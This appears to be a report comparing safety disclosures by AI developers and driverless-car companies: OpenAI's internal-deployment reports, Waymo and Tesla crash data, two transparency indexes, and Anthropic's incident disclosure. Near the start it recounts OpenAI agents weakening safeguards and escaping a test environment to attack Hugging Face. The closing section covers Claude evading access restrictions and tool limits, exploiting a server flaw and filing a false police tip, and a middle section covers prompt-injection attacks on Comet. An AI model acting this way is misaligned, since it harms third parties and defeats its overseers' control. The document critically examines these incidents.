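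On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that they fell short of Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. With enough access, an assessor could read a few hundred sessions and report how often the classifier was wrong, while keeping the sessions private. OpenAI could also make its figures more useful without outside help by publishing the number of tasks behind each rate and the share with unclear outcomes.

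### A proposal for reporting on internal use

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core computer systems. It includes models that customers can also use. The table compares its 15 questions, grouped into four categories, with OpenAI's September report.

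| Category | What developers should disclose | OpenAI's September report |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones | Did not say which models ran the coding agents |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research | None |
| Capabilities | Share of the computing for running models internally that goes to these models | Gave dollars per researcher instead |
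| Capabilities | How internal models' abilities differ from those of public models | Early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber abilities |
| Usage | Kinds of task | A detailed breakdown across six phases of research |
| Usage | How long models work without human steering | How often people intervened, but no durations |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews, and how | None |
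| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place | A general account of monitoring and restrictions |
| Safety mitigations | How the developer has tested its safeguards | Mentioned simulated attacks, without results |
| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misaligned behaviour and of how well people can monitor the model | None |
| Governance | Prohibited uses | No list, but some restrictions on Astra |
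| Governance | Rules and reporting channels for staff | None |
| Governance | Worrying behaviour the developer monitors, and its planned responses | A promise to slow or stop if safeguards were inadequate, but no list of behaviours |
| Governance | How the developer reviews and updates its practices | Changes after one incident, but no regular schedule |
| Governance | Who has access | None |

OpenAI disclosed most about usage, and it also published success rates, which are not on the list of questions drawn up by Charnock and colleagues. They chose questions that would help outsiders judge risk, and they considered asking about task length but gave it a lower priority. Regulators can learn little from a high success rate about what happens when an agent does something harmful.

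Charnock and colleagues also picked four disclosures that they thought would bring large benefits with little burden on developers. OpenAI's September report covers three of them in general terms: how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how the company responds to worrying behaviour. It omits the fourth, the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. This omission matters because agents now write much of the code involved. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

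The report was more specific about OpenAI's response to an incident in July, when some of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It published a chart of how the pause and later restrictions affected its use of computing.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the missing information elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's accounts of how it monitors internal coding agents and how employees can raise concerns. Alongside the November report, OpenAI published a separate text on managing risk that covers isolated test environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring, according to Techkoll's *OpenAI publicerar egna mätningar av hur kodningsagenter påverkar AI-forskningen* (2026). The November report added a section on a measure called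 OpenAI ECI.

Developers have reasons to withhold some details. A full description of the safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Competitors could also feel pressure to devote more computing to internal research if they learn that one company is doing so. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside evaluators. They suggest reporting computing in relative figures that don't reveal the amounts.

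Even relative figures can reveal more than a developer states. OpenAI reported that in the week after it placed new restrictions on Astra in August, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. If A and O are the original amounts for Astra-class and other models, then

0.172 × O ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × A,

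so O is about 2.9 times A, and Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the total. OpenAI did not state that share, though a competitor could work it out in a minute.

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. OpenAI published its two reports 73 days apart but has given no date for a third. It would have to publish one by 16 February 2027 to keep to the proposed schedule.

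A regular schedule would not make the reports easier to verify. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders have few ways to check what a developer reports about its internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because California already requires large developers to publish how they manage the risks of internal use, and regulators could later hold a false account against them. This argument is more convincing for safeguards than for success rates. The law does not require OpenAI to publish its success rates, and they help it sell its agents.

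## Driverless cars: crash and mileage reports from Waymo and Tesla

Since 2021, a federal rule has required companies that run driverless cars on US roads to report their crashes to the government. Tesla released its best-known self-driving demonstration in 2016, a video of a Model X driving through city streets and along a highway, then finding a parking space. The video opened with a statement that "the person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons" and that the car was driving itself. This Is Tucson reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video with the words "no human input at all".

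The public learned in January 2023 how Tesla had made the video, from testimony in a lawsuit over a 2018 crash that killed a former Apple engineer. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, had testified the previous July that the video showed abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023). The car was following a predetermined route, and human drivers intervened to take control (Boing Boing's *tesla exective admits 2016 self driving demo video was staged* (2023)).

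Musk reportedly told staff that he would present the video as showing what the car would be able to do, not what it could already do. But its opening text is in the present tense, as The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* notes. Because the video hid the help the car received, it is weaker evidence that the car could complete the drive even once, and it resembles the sandpaper commercial that the Supreme Court ruled deceptive.

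### The federal crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports since 2021 under a Standing General Order, which now names 106 companies. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in Waymo's robotaxis. It also covers "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises, such as the Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature Tesla sells to car owners. Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

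| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly | No report |

NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. It dropped a one-day reporting deadline, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, and stopped asking for reports of many minor bumps in which another vehicle hit the driverless car. In May 2026, NHTSA announced in *Agency Information Collection Activities* that the order would stay unchanged while the agency works on a permanent regulation.

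The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports alone. NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement, explaining that the reports are an early warning of defects, not a means of "apples-to-apples" comparison, and that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. This is reasonable for finding defects, since one strange crash can be enough to reveal a fault.

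### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage each year and how often the cars "disengaged", meaning that the human safety driver took over. The last of these reports cover more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

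California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Companies had to decide which takeovers to count, and they used different criteria. Even the DMV has described the requirement in different ways. Its 2026 announcement refers to takeovers caused by a technology failure "or other concern", while its *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies had to report any deactivation, including routine ones. A company that told its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt would look worse on miles per disengagement than one that let its cars carry on, even if its testing was safer.

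Companies also chose where to test, and a mediocre system in a quiet suburb can go longer without help than a better one in central San Francisco. The reports excluded services running under a deployment permit, which companies get after testing, so they could leave out a company's most mature operations.

California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 and dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacements it had proposed in February include reports of traffic violations, driverless cars that get stuck, and system failures that make a test driver take over. Companies would also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 m/s at a rate of more than 5 m/s² on faster roads. Sensors can measure this without anyone judging whether it mattered, although hard braking is sometimes the right response. Companies would also report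 miles driven in both testing and deployment, which the federal reports omit and which are needed to calculate crash rates, at least for California.

### From a crash count to a fair comparison

Suppose that company A reports 60 injury crashes and company B reports 10. A looks six times as dangerous. But A has driven 20 million miles in San Francisco and B has driven 5 million in Phoenix, so their rates per million miles are

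A: 60/20 = 3.0 and B: 10/5 = 2.0.

A still has more injury crashes per mile than B, but it does better when each is compared with human drivers on similar streets. Waymo estimates that those drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so A has 55% fewer than human drivers and B has 3% more. B's result is much less certain because it is based on only 10 crashes. Its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from half the human rate to nearly twice it.

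The type of road matters for the same reason. Waymo's figures for human drivers exclude freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. If B added 5 million freeway miles with no injury crashes, its rate would halve even if its driving on city streets did not improve.

The comparison also has to count the same thing for both companies and human drivers. US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3. Using a figure for crashes, such as the 2.1 per million miles in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look much worse than them.

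### Waymo's mileage and crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, voluntarily publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. The total reached 271.3 million by June 2026, across Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo takes its crash data from the federal reports and lists the report numbers, so outsiders can check which crashes it counted.

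The human baseline comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, without freeways. Waymo then adjusts it for where its cars drive. If a share mᵢ of Waymo's miles is in area i, and human drivers crash there at a rate bᵢ, the baseline is

Σ mᵢ × bᵢ.

Roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to compensate. The combined human baseline is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the baseline would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74%.

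The table gives Waymo's results for the main types of injury crash, regardless of who was at fault. The ranges allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but treat the human baseline as exact. For example, Waymo's seven pedestrian crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4. Human drivers would be expected to have 93, so the range for Waymo is 3% to 16% of the human rate, or a reduction of 84% to 97%.

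| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
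| Follow-on from an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. A driverless car can do less to avoid being hit from behind, which may explain why the reduction in these collisions is the smallest.

There were about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with 58 expected, a reduction of 95%. Because the count is so small, the uncertainty range for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

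*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, is the most recent of the peer-reviewed papers that Waymo cites for its method, and covers 56.7 million miles. It found crash reductions of 96% at intersections, 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists and motorcyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The newer figures cover nearly five times as many miles and are much the same, so the early results were probably not due to chance.

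### Outside checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) excluded duplicate reports and counted only crashes that researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo had 64 of these in driverless operation over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). IIHS found that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage.

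IIHS's results varied more by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco figures cover different crashes and periods, so they do not contradict each other, but the gap is a reason to check Waymo's high baseline for the city, which is the rate of injury crashes expected from human drivers there. San Francisco accounts for over half of all the injury crashes expected from human drivers. Even if its true baseline were half as high, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 76%.

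*Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study from October 2026, examines the mix of crash types in reports from all companies. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, which is consistent with Waymo's results. The study does not use mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash.

Critics say the average human driver is too easy to beat because the baseline includes old cars without modern safety equipment (ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data*). It also includes drunk and tired drivers. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re tested the objection about old cars using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted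 Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Old cars therefore explain little of the difference. Nobody has the mileage data needed to make a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers.

*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo's injury rate counts these miles, but an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, while a human-driven car always has at least one person. This probably makes the rate look somewhat better, but it can't explain most of the difference from human drivers, because crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

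Waymo's cars have not driven far enough to establish how their rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers. Americans have about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so at the national rate one would expect only three or four in 271 million miles. Crash rates also don't measure other kinds of harm. In a letter to NHTSA, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited a news report that five Waymo cars had blocked emergency workers during a shooting, and asked the agency to collect mileage data and reports of such incidents (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

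### Tesla's claims about driver assistance

Most of the senators' letter concerns Tesla. Drawing on a Reuters investigation, it quotes the company's chief financial officer as saying that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than a human-driven one, and describes a chart from Musk that claimed 85% fewer crashes. The letter makes four objections to Tesla's method:

- Tesla compared its own crashes with airbag deployments to national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
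- It compared fairly new Teslas with the average US car, which is much older.
- It counted a crash only if FSD was on within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data sent automatically by the car, which may never arrive if the crash destroys the transmitter.

All four could make FSD look safer than it is, though probably not equally. In the Swiss Re comparison, the newest human-driven cars had roughly 14% to 20% fewer claims than the average car. If the same held for Tesla's crashes, correcting for vehicle age would lower the 85% figure only to a little over 80%. The mismatch between airbags and towing is more serious because it changes what counts as a crash. The senators note that Tesla could have used national airbag figures instead.

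The five-second rule excludes a crash if the driver takes over from a dangerous manoeuvre eight seconds before impact. A longer window would include some crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Tesla could publish counts for both windows. Its safety report acknowledges that poor connections and damaged equipment can prevent the company from recording some events.

A human has to supervise FSD, so its crash rate measures the car and the driver together. Even a perfect comparison would not show how safely FSD drives by itself.

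### What Tesla withheld

NHTSA publishes the crash reports every month, including a written account of each crash, but companies can ask it to withhold confidential business information. For most of a year, Tesla withheld every account of its robotaxi crashes. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reports that Tesla argued it would "suffer financial harm" because competitors could use the accounts to judge its progress. Waymo, Zoox and the other operators published their accounts, although they faced the same risk.

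With so little information, outsiders relied on the crash count. Early in 2026, Electrek estimated from 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers, according to Particle News' *Teslas Austin Robotaxi Pilot Hits 14 Crashes*. If only 22% of those crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS study, about three would remain, or 3.8 per million miles. That is close to the national average of 3.3, but with three crashes the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 11. The 22% may also be too low for Tesla, because the newer federal rules exclude more minor crashes. The count was therefore not enough to tell whether Tesla's robotaxis were better or worse than human drivers.

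In May 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had released the accounts of all 17 crashes to date. All involved Model Y cars in Austin with an employee on board to monitor safety. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In five, the Tesla was driving itself when it hit a stationary object: a metal chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck. In two others, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into an obstacle, a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Thirteen crashes caused only property damage, and one led to hospital treatment.

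Withholding the accounts had therefore hidden facts that helped Tesla as well as some that embarrassed it. Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, acknowledged that other drivers had caused many of the crashes. Tesla has kept releasing accounts of robotaxi crashes, including one from September in which a car hit a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph and a passenger reported seeking medical care (The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*).

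Tesla still withholds details of crashes involving its driver assistance, which is in far more cars. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with the system on. The public reports do not explain why the cars stopped. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) noted similar redactions in the report on another fatal crash. The senators asked NHTSA why it allows Tesla to withhold these details. The agency had said in May that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more.

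Tesla has also kept details of its newest vehicle private. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information (Rivers, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, November 2026).

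## What the makers of thirty AI agents disclose

Outsiders mostly depend on what companies that sell AI agents choose to publish, because these companies do not file reports like the crash reports that driverless-car companies file. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, February 2026) records what the makers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025. Most had published plenty about what their products could do but little about safety.

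Staufer and colleagues found 95 candidate agents with the help of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, then checked them against existing lists. To qualify, an agent had to work towards a broad goal with limited supervision, handle varied tasks and be able to change things, such as files or web forms. It also had to be open to the public and usable without programming skills. The researchers excluded agents that only write code, but kept Claude Code because people can use it for general tasks. The product or its maker also had to be prominent; for example, a company valuation of $1 billion was enough.

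The final list has 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields, from its price and legal owner to the actions that need a user's approval. Eight of the fields cover safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks the developer evaluated, its test results, outside testing, benchmark scores, arrangements for reporting security flaws, and known incidents.

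The researchers used only public information, including manuals, demos, papers and company policies. They opened accounts to look at the products where they could, but did not test them. A second researcher reviewed every entry. In the index, "None found" means they found no public information, while "None" means they confirmed something did not exist.

On 12 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded in any form, and 4 of 30 gave substantive comments. The holidays may have kept some companies from replying. The researchers point out that the previous year's index, which had a higher response rate, included more academic groups.

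### Who disclosed most and least

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, or 56%. In the rest of the index, the share was about 8%. Business platforms were missing the most safety information, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat assistants.

| What the developer made public | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws | 18 |
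| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| Scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 |

The four products with safety evaluations of their own were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are among the 13 products with the most autonomy, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, so the other nine had no such evaluations.

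The count of four may be too high. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues count only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as having a dedicated system card, the document in which a developer describes a system's tests, limits and safeguards. For Claude Code, they cite a section on agents in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported the most about safety. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's products had information in just one. These counts are a rough guide to transparency, partly because one of the fields is for known incidents. Claude Code's entry in that field lists a spying campaign that used AI. A product that had no incidents could get "None found" and so appear less transparent.

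### Perplexity's Comet

One of the paper's three detailed product studies covers Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, made by the AI company Perplexity. Once a user gives Comet a task, it works through the steps alone, and the user can't easily redirect it before it finishes. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

Staufer and colleagues found no published safety evaluation methods or results for Perplexity's Comet, no benchmark scores and no outside testing arranged by the company. Perplexity had, however, published research on preventing prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page for an agent to follow.

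Outside security researchers supplied some of the missing information. In 2025, they showed that a malicious web page could give Comet commands and that a specially written link could extract data from a user's connected services. Their reports show that the attacks were possible but do not measure how often they would succeed against ordinary users.

Comet's behaviour on other companies' websites is also disputed. Many sites have a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated programs should avoid. Perplexity argues that the file should not apply to its assistants, because they "work just like a human assistant" when they fetch a page for someone. Perplexity has a point, since an ordinary browser ignores robots.txt too. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent, and then sued. If an agent looks like a human visitor, a site's owner can't set separate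 rules for agents or find out afterwards what an agent did.

### Why a model's system card does not cover the product

Nearly all 30 products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and most of their makers did not develop the model they use. A model's system card describes tests that the model's developer ran with its own harness and tools. A company that builds an agent on the model may change the harness, add tools, grant wider permissions or sell to different users, any of which can alter the risk.

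Suppose a system card reports that a model follows hidden instructions on 1% of malicious web pages. A product that reads one such page has a 1% chance of obeying the attacker. If an agent reads 50, and each is an independent risk, the chance that it obeys at least once is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39.

The harm depends on the product's permissions. An assistant that can only summarise pages might give the user a false summary, while one with access to email might forward private messages. Many of the attacks on the email assistant will fail if it asks the user before sending anything. The system card would give the same 1% for all these products.

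Responsibility can also be split among several companies. HubSpot, which sells business software, offers a platform called Breeze where customers build agents from templates. OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the templates and tools, and the customer fills in the details and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use of these agents, which run on models that its customers can't inspect.

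HubSpot publishes security and privacy certificates. It also names a firm that tested Breeze by trying to break into it, but doesn't disclose the firm's methods or results. The certificates are useful to a buyer worried about stored data, but they don't show how often an agent updates the wrong customer's record.

Model system cards are still worth reading, because a weakness in a model can affect every product built on it. Staufer and colleagues note that evaluation may be easier when so many products share a few models. OpenAI can go beyond a model system card with ChatGPT Agent, because it controls both the model and the harness and can see how people use the product. Most makers of agents can't do the same without help from a model's developer.

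### Scoring the companies behind the models

A second index, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which such products run. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four cover the resources that went into a company's main model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects.

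Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

The final average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did better on the rules they set for users than on what users actually did:

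| Topic | Examples of what the index covers | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Amount of use, kinds of request, countries | 25% |
| Impact | Monthly users, largest government contracts, an assessment of benefits | 29% |
| Monitoring after release | Reporting of security and misuse incidents, legal protection for outside researchers | 43% |
| Acceptable use policy | Prohibited uses, how often the company enforces its rules | 69% |

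Wan and colleagues praised Anthropic's published usage statistics, but found that no company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) found that 13 organisations had made uneven progress in documenting the effects of foundation models after release. Its researchers reviewed more than 150 sources, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). They warn that companies increasingly share such information only in private.

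### How much transparency fell

The average score fell by 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) acknowledges that the criteria changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter.

The set of companies also changed. Four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5, which lowered the mean. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025, about 5 or 6 points less than the year before, so most of the 17-point fall came from the change in which companies were scored.

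Some companies became less open. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and the ten without a score had declined or not replied. One of the ten said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers, although the three highest scorers all have that focus. The six companies whose reports the researchers compiled averaged 25. If the ten had also scored 25, the mean for all 23 would have been about 34.

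### What a high score means

Both indexes measure what companies document, and that documentation may be neither true nor useful. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that earlier editions gave points for useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation". The 2025 edition instead requires a list of abilities that the developer specifically trained the model to have. It also counts an evaluation as reproducible only if the company has released the code and prompts.

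A company can earn points without providing the underlying facts. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, received full marks for usage data even though no company gave detailed figures on the amount of use. The likely reason is a rule that gives developers a point for saying they lack some information and naming who holds it. Writer said it lacked information from its customers about how they used its models. The rule is fair to Writer, but a reader who sees a score of 100% would expect to find the data.

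Companies can also tailor their reports to the checklist. Almost all of IBM's answers copied the format of sample answers the researchers supplied. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the others. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to companies revealing facts that outsiders could not have found. They add that companies that decline to write a report may be less open in general.

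Their data support both explanations. On six indicators that depend on material anyone can see, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. The gap in total scores is proportionally much larger, so the reports themselves probably account for much of it. This is not necessarily a fault, since Wan and colleagues want the index to change how companies behave as well as measure it. IBM's report, for example, disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million to build.

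An older objection concerns what the index means by transparency. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the first edition really measured how well companies documented commercial products. The research group EleutherAI also published the critique. Nathan Lambert defined transparency as "openness in good faith".

The 2025 edition separates openness, meaning public access to a model's weights, from public information about a company's practices. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta release weights but scored from 26 to 31 or 32. The distinction makes sense because outsiders can use the weights to test a model but cannot learn from them who uses it or what happens as a result.

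The AI Agent Index relies on public sources, so Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed tests that companies ran privately. For this reason, they separate "None found" from "None". They also published the full data and invite corrections. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* described safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The index establishes that disclosure is lagging, but the researchers did not test the products, so they could not show which ones were dangerous.

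Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that governments may need to require more, as some US states have begun to do for large developers. Such a requirement would have to go beyond the two checklists to show how well agents work. Neither the 45 fields nor the 100 indicators include how often a product completes its users' tasks, so a company could get full marks on both without publishing any success rate from ordinary use.

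## Incident reports: Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure and the new state laws

An incident report is an account of a particular failure or harm, given to the public or to an authority. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published one about its own models, titled *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites and servers in ways the company had not intended.

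Most of the cases came from a review of run logs that Anthropic began in July. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the review started with cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system and is supposed to have no internet access, and then added other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Staff first looked for incidents as serious as those the company had reported in July and September, found no more, and then looked for milder ones. In October they were still reviewing lower-risk logs, internal use and training runs.

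Anthropic sorted what it found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on Claude's tool for reading web pages

Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

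### The Philadelphia tip

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 18 July, Claude reached a page that described an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the police. It left the name and contact fields empty and wrote that it remembered seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the site contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

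The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" and said unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and notified the police on 7 October, nine days later. Anthropic dates the notification to 8 October, the day it met the police, and says it shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete. That reasonably explains the nine days but not the 72, when Anthropic did not know what its model had done. If the tip had reached a detective, an investigation could have gone wrong for more than two months before anyone at Anthropic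 noticed.

Anthropic also said that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal. Whatever Claude's motive, the tip would have misled a detective who read it.

The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline, stopped running others, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It also built new tools that blocked every case in the report when staff tested them, though this was a weak test because the developers already knew those cases.

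Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to the Korean forum summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But customers give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so Anthropic also relies on training and on classifiers that monitor for bad behaviour. It acknowledged that training alone is not yet enough.

### What outsiders can check

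Anthropic ran the models, searched the logs, decided what counted as an incident and chose which examples to describe. Rijo points out that the company did not give the number of incidents, the number of logs it reviewed or the share of runs affected. Readers therefore cannot calculate an incident rate from the October report or tell how many other forms like the police tip there were.

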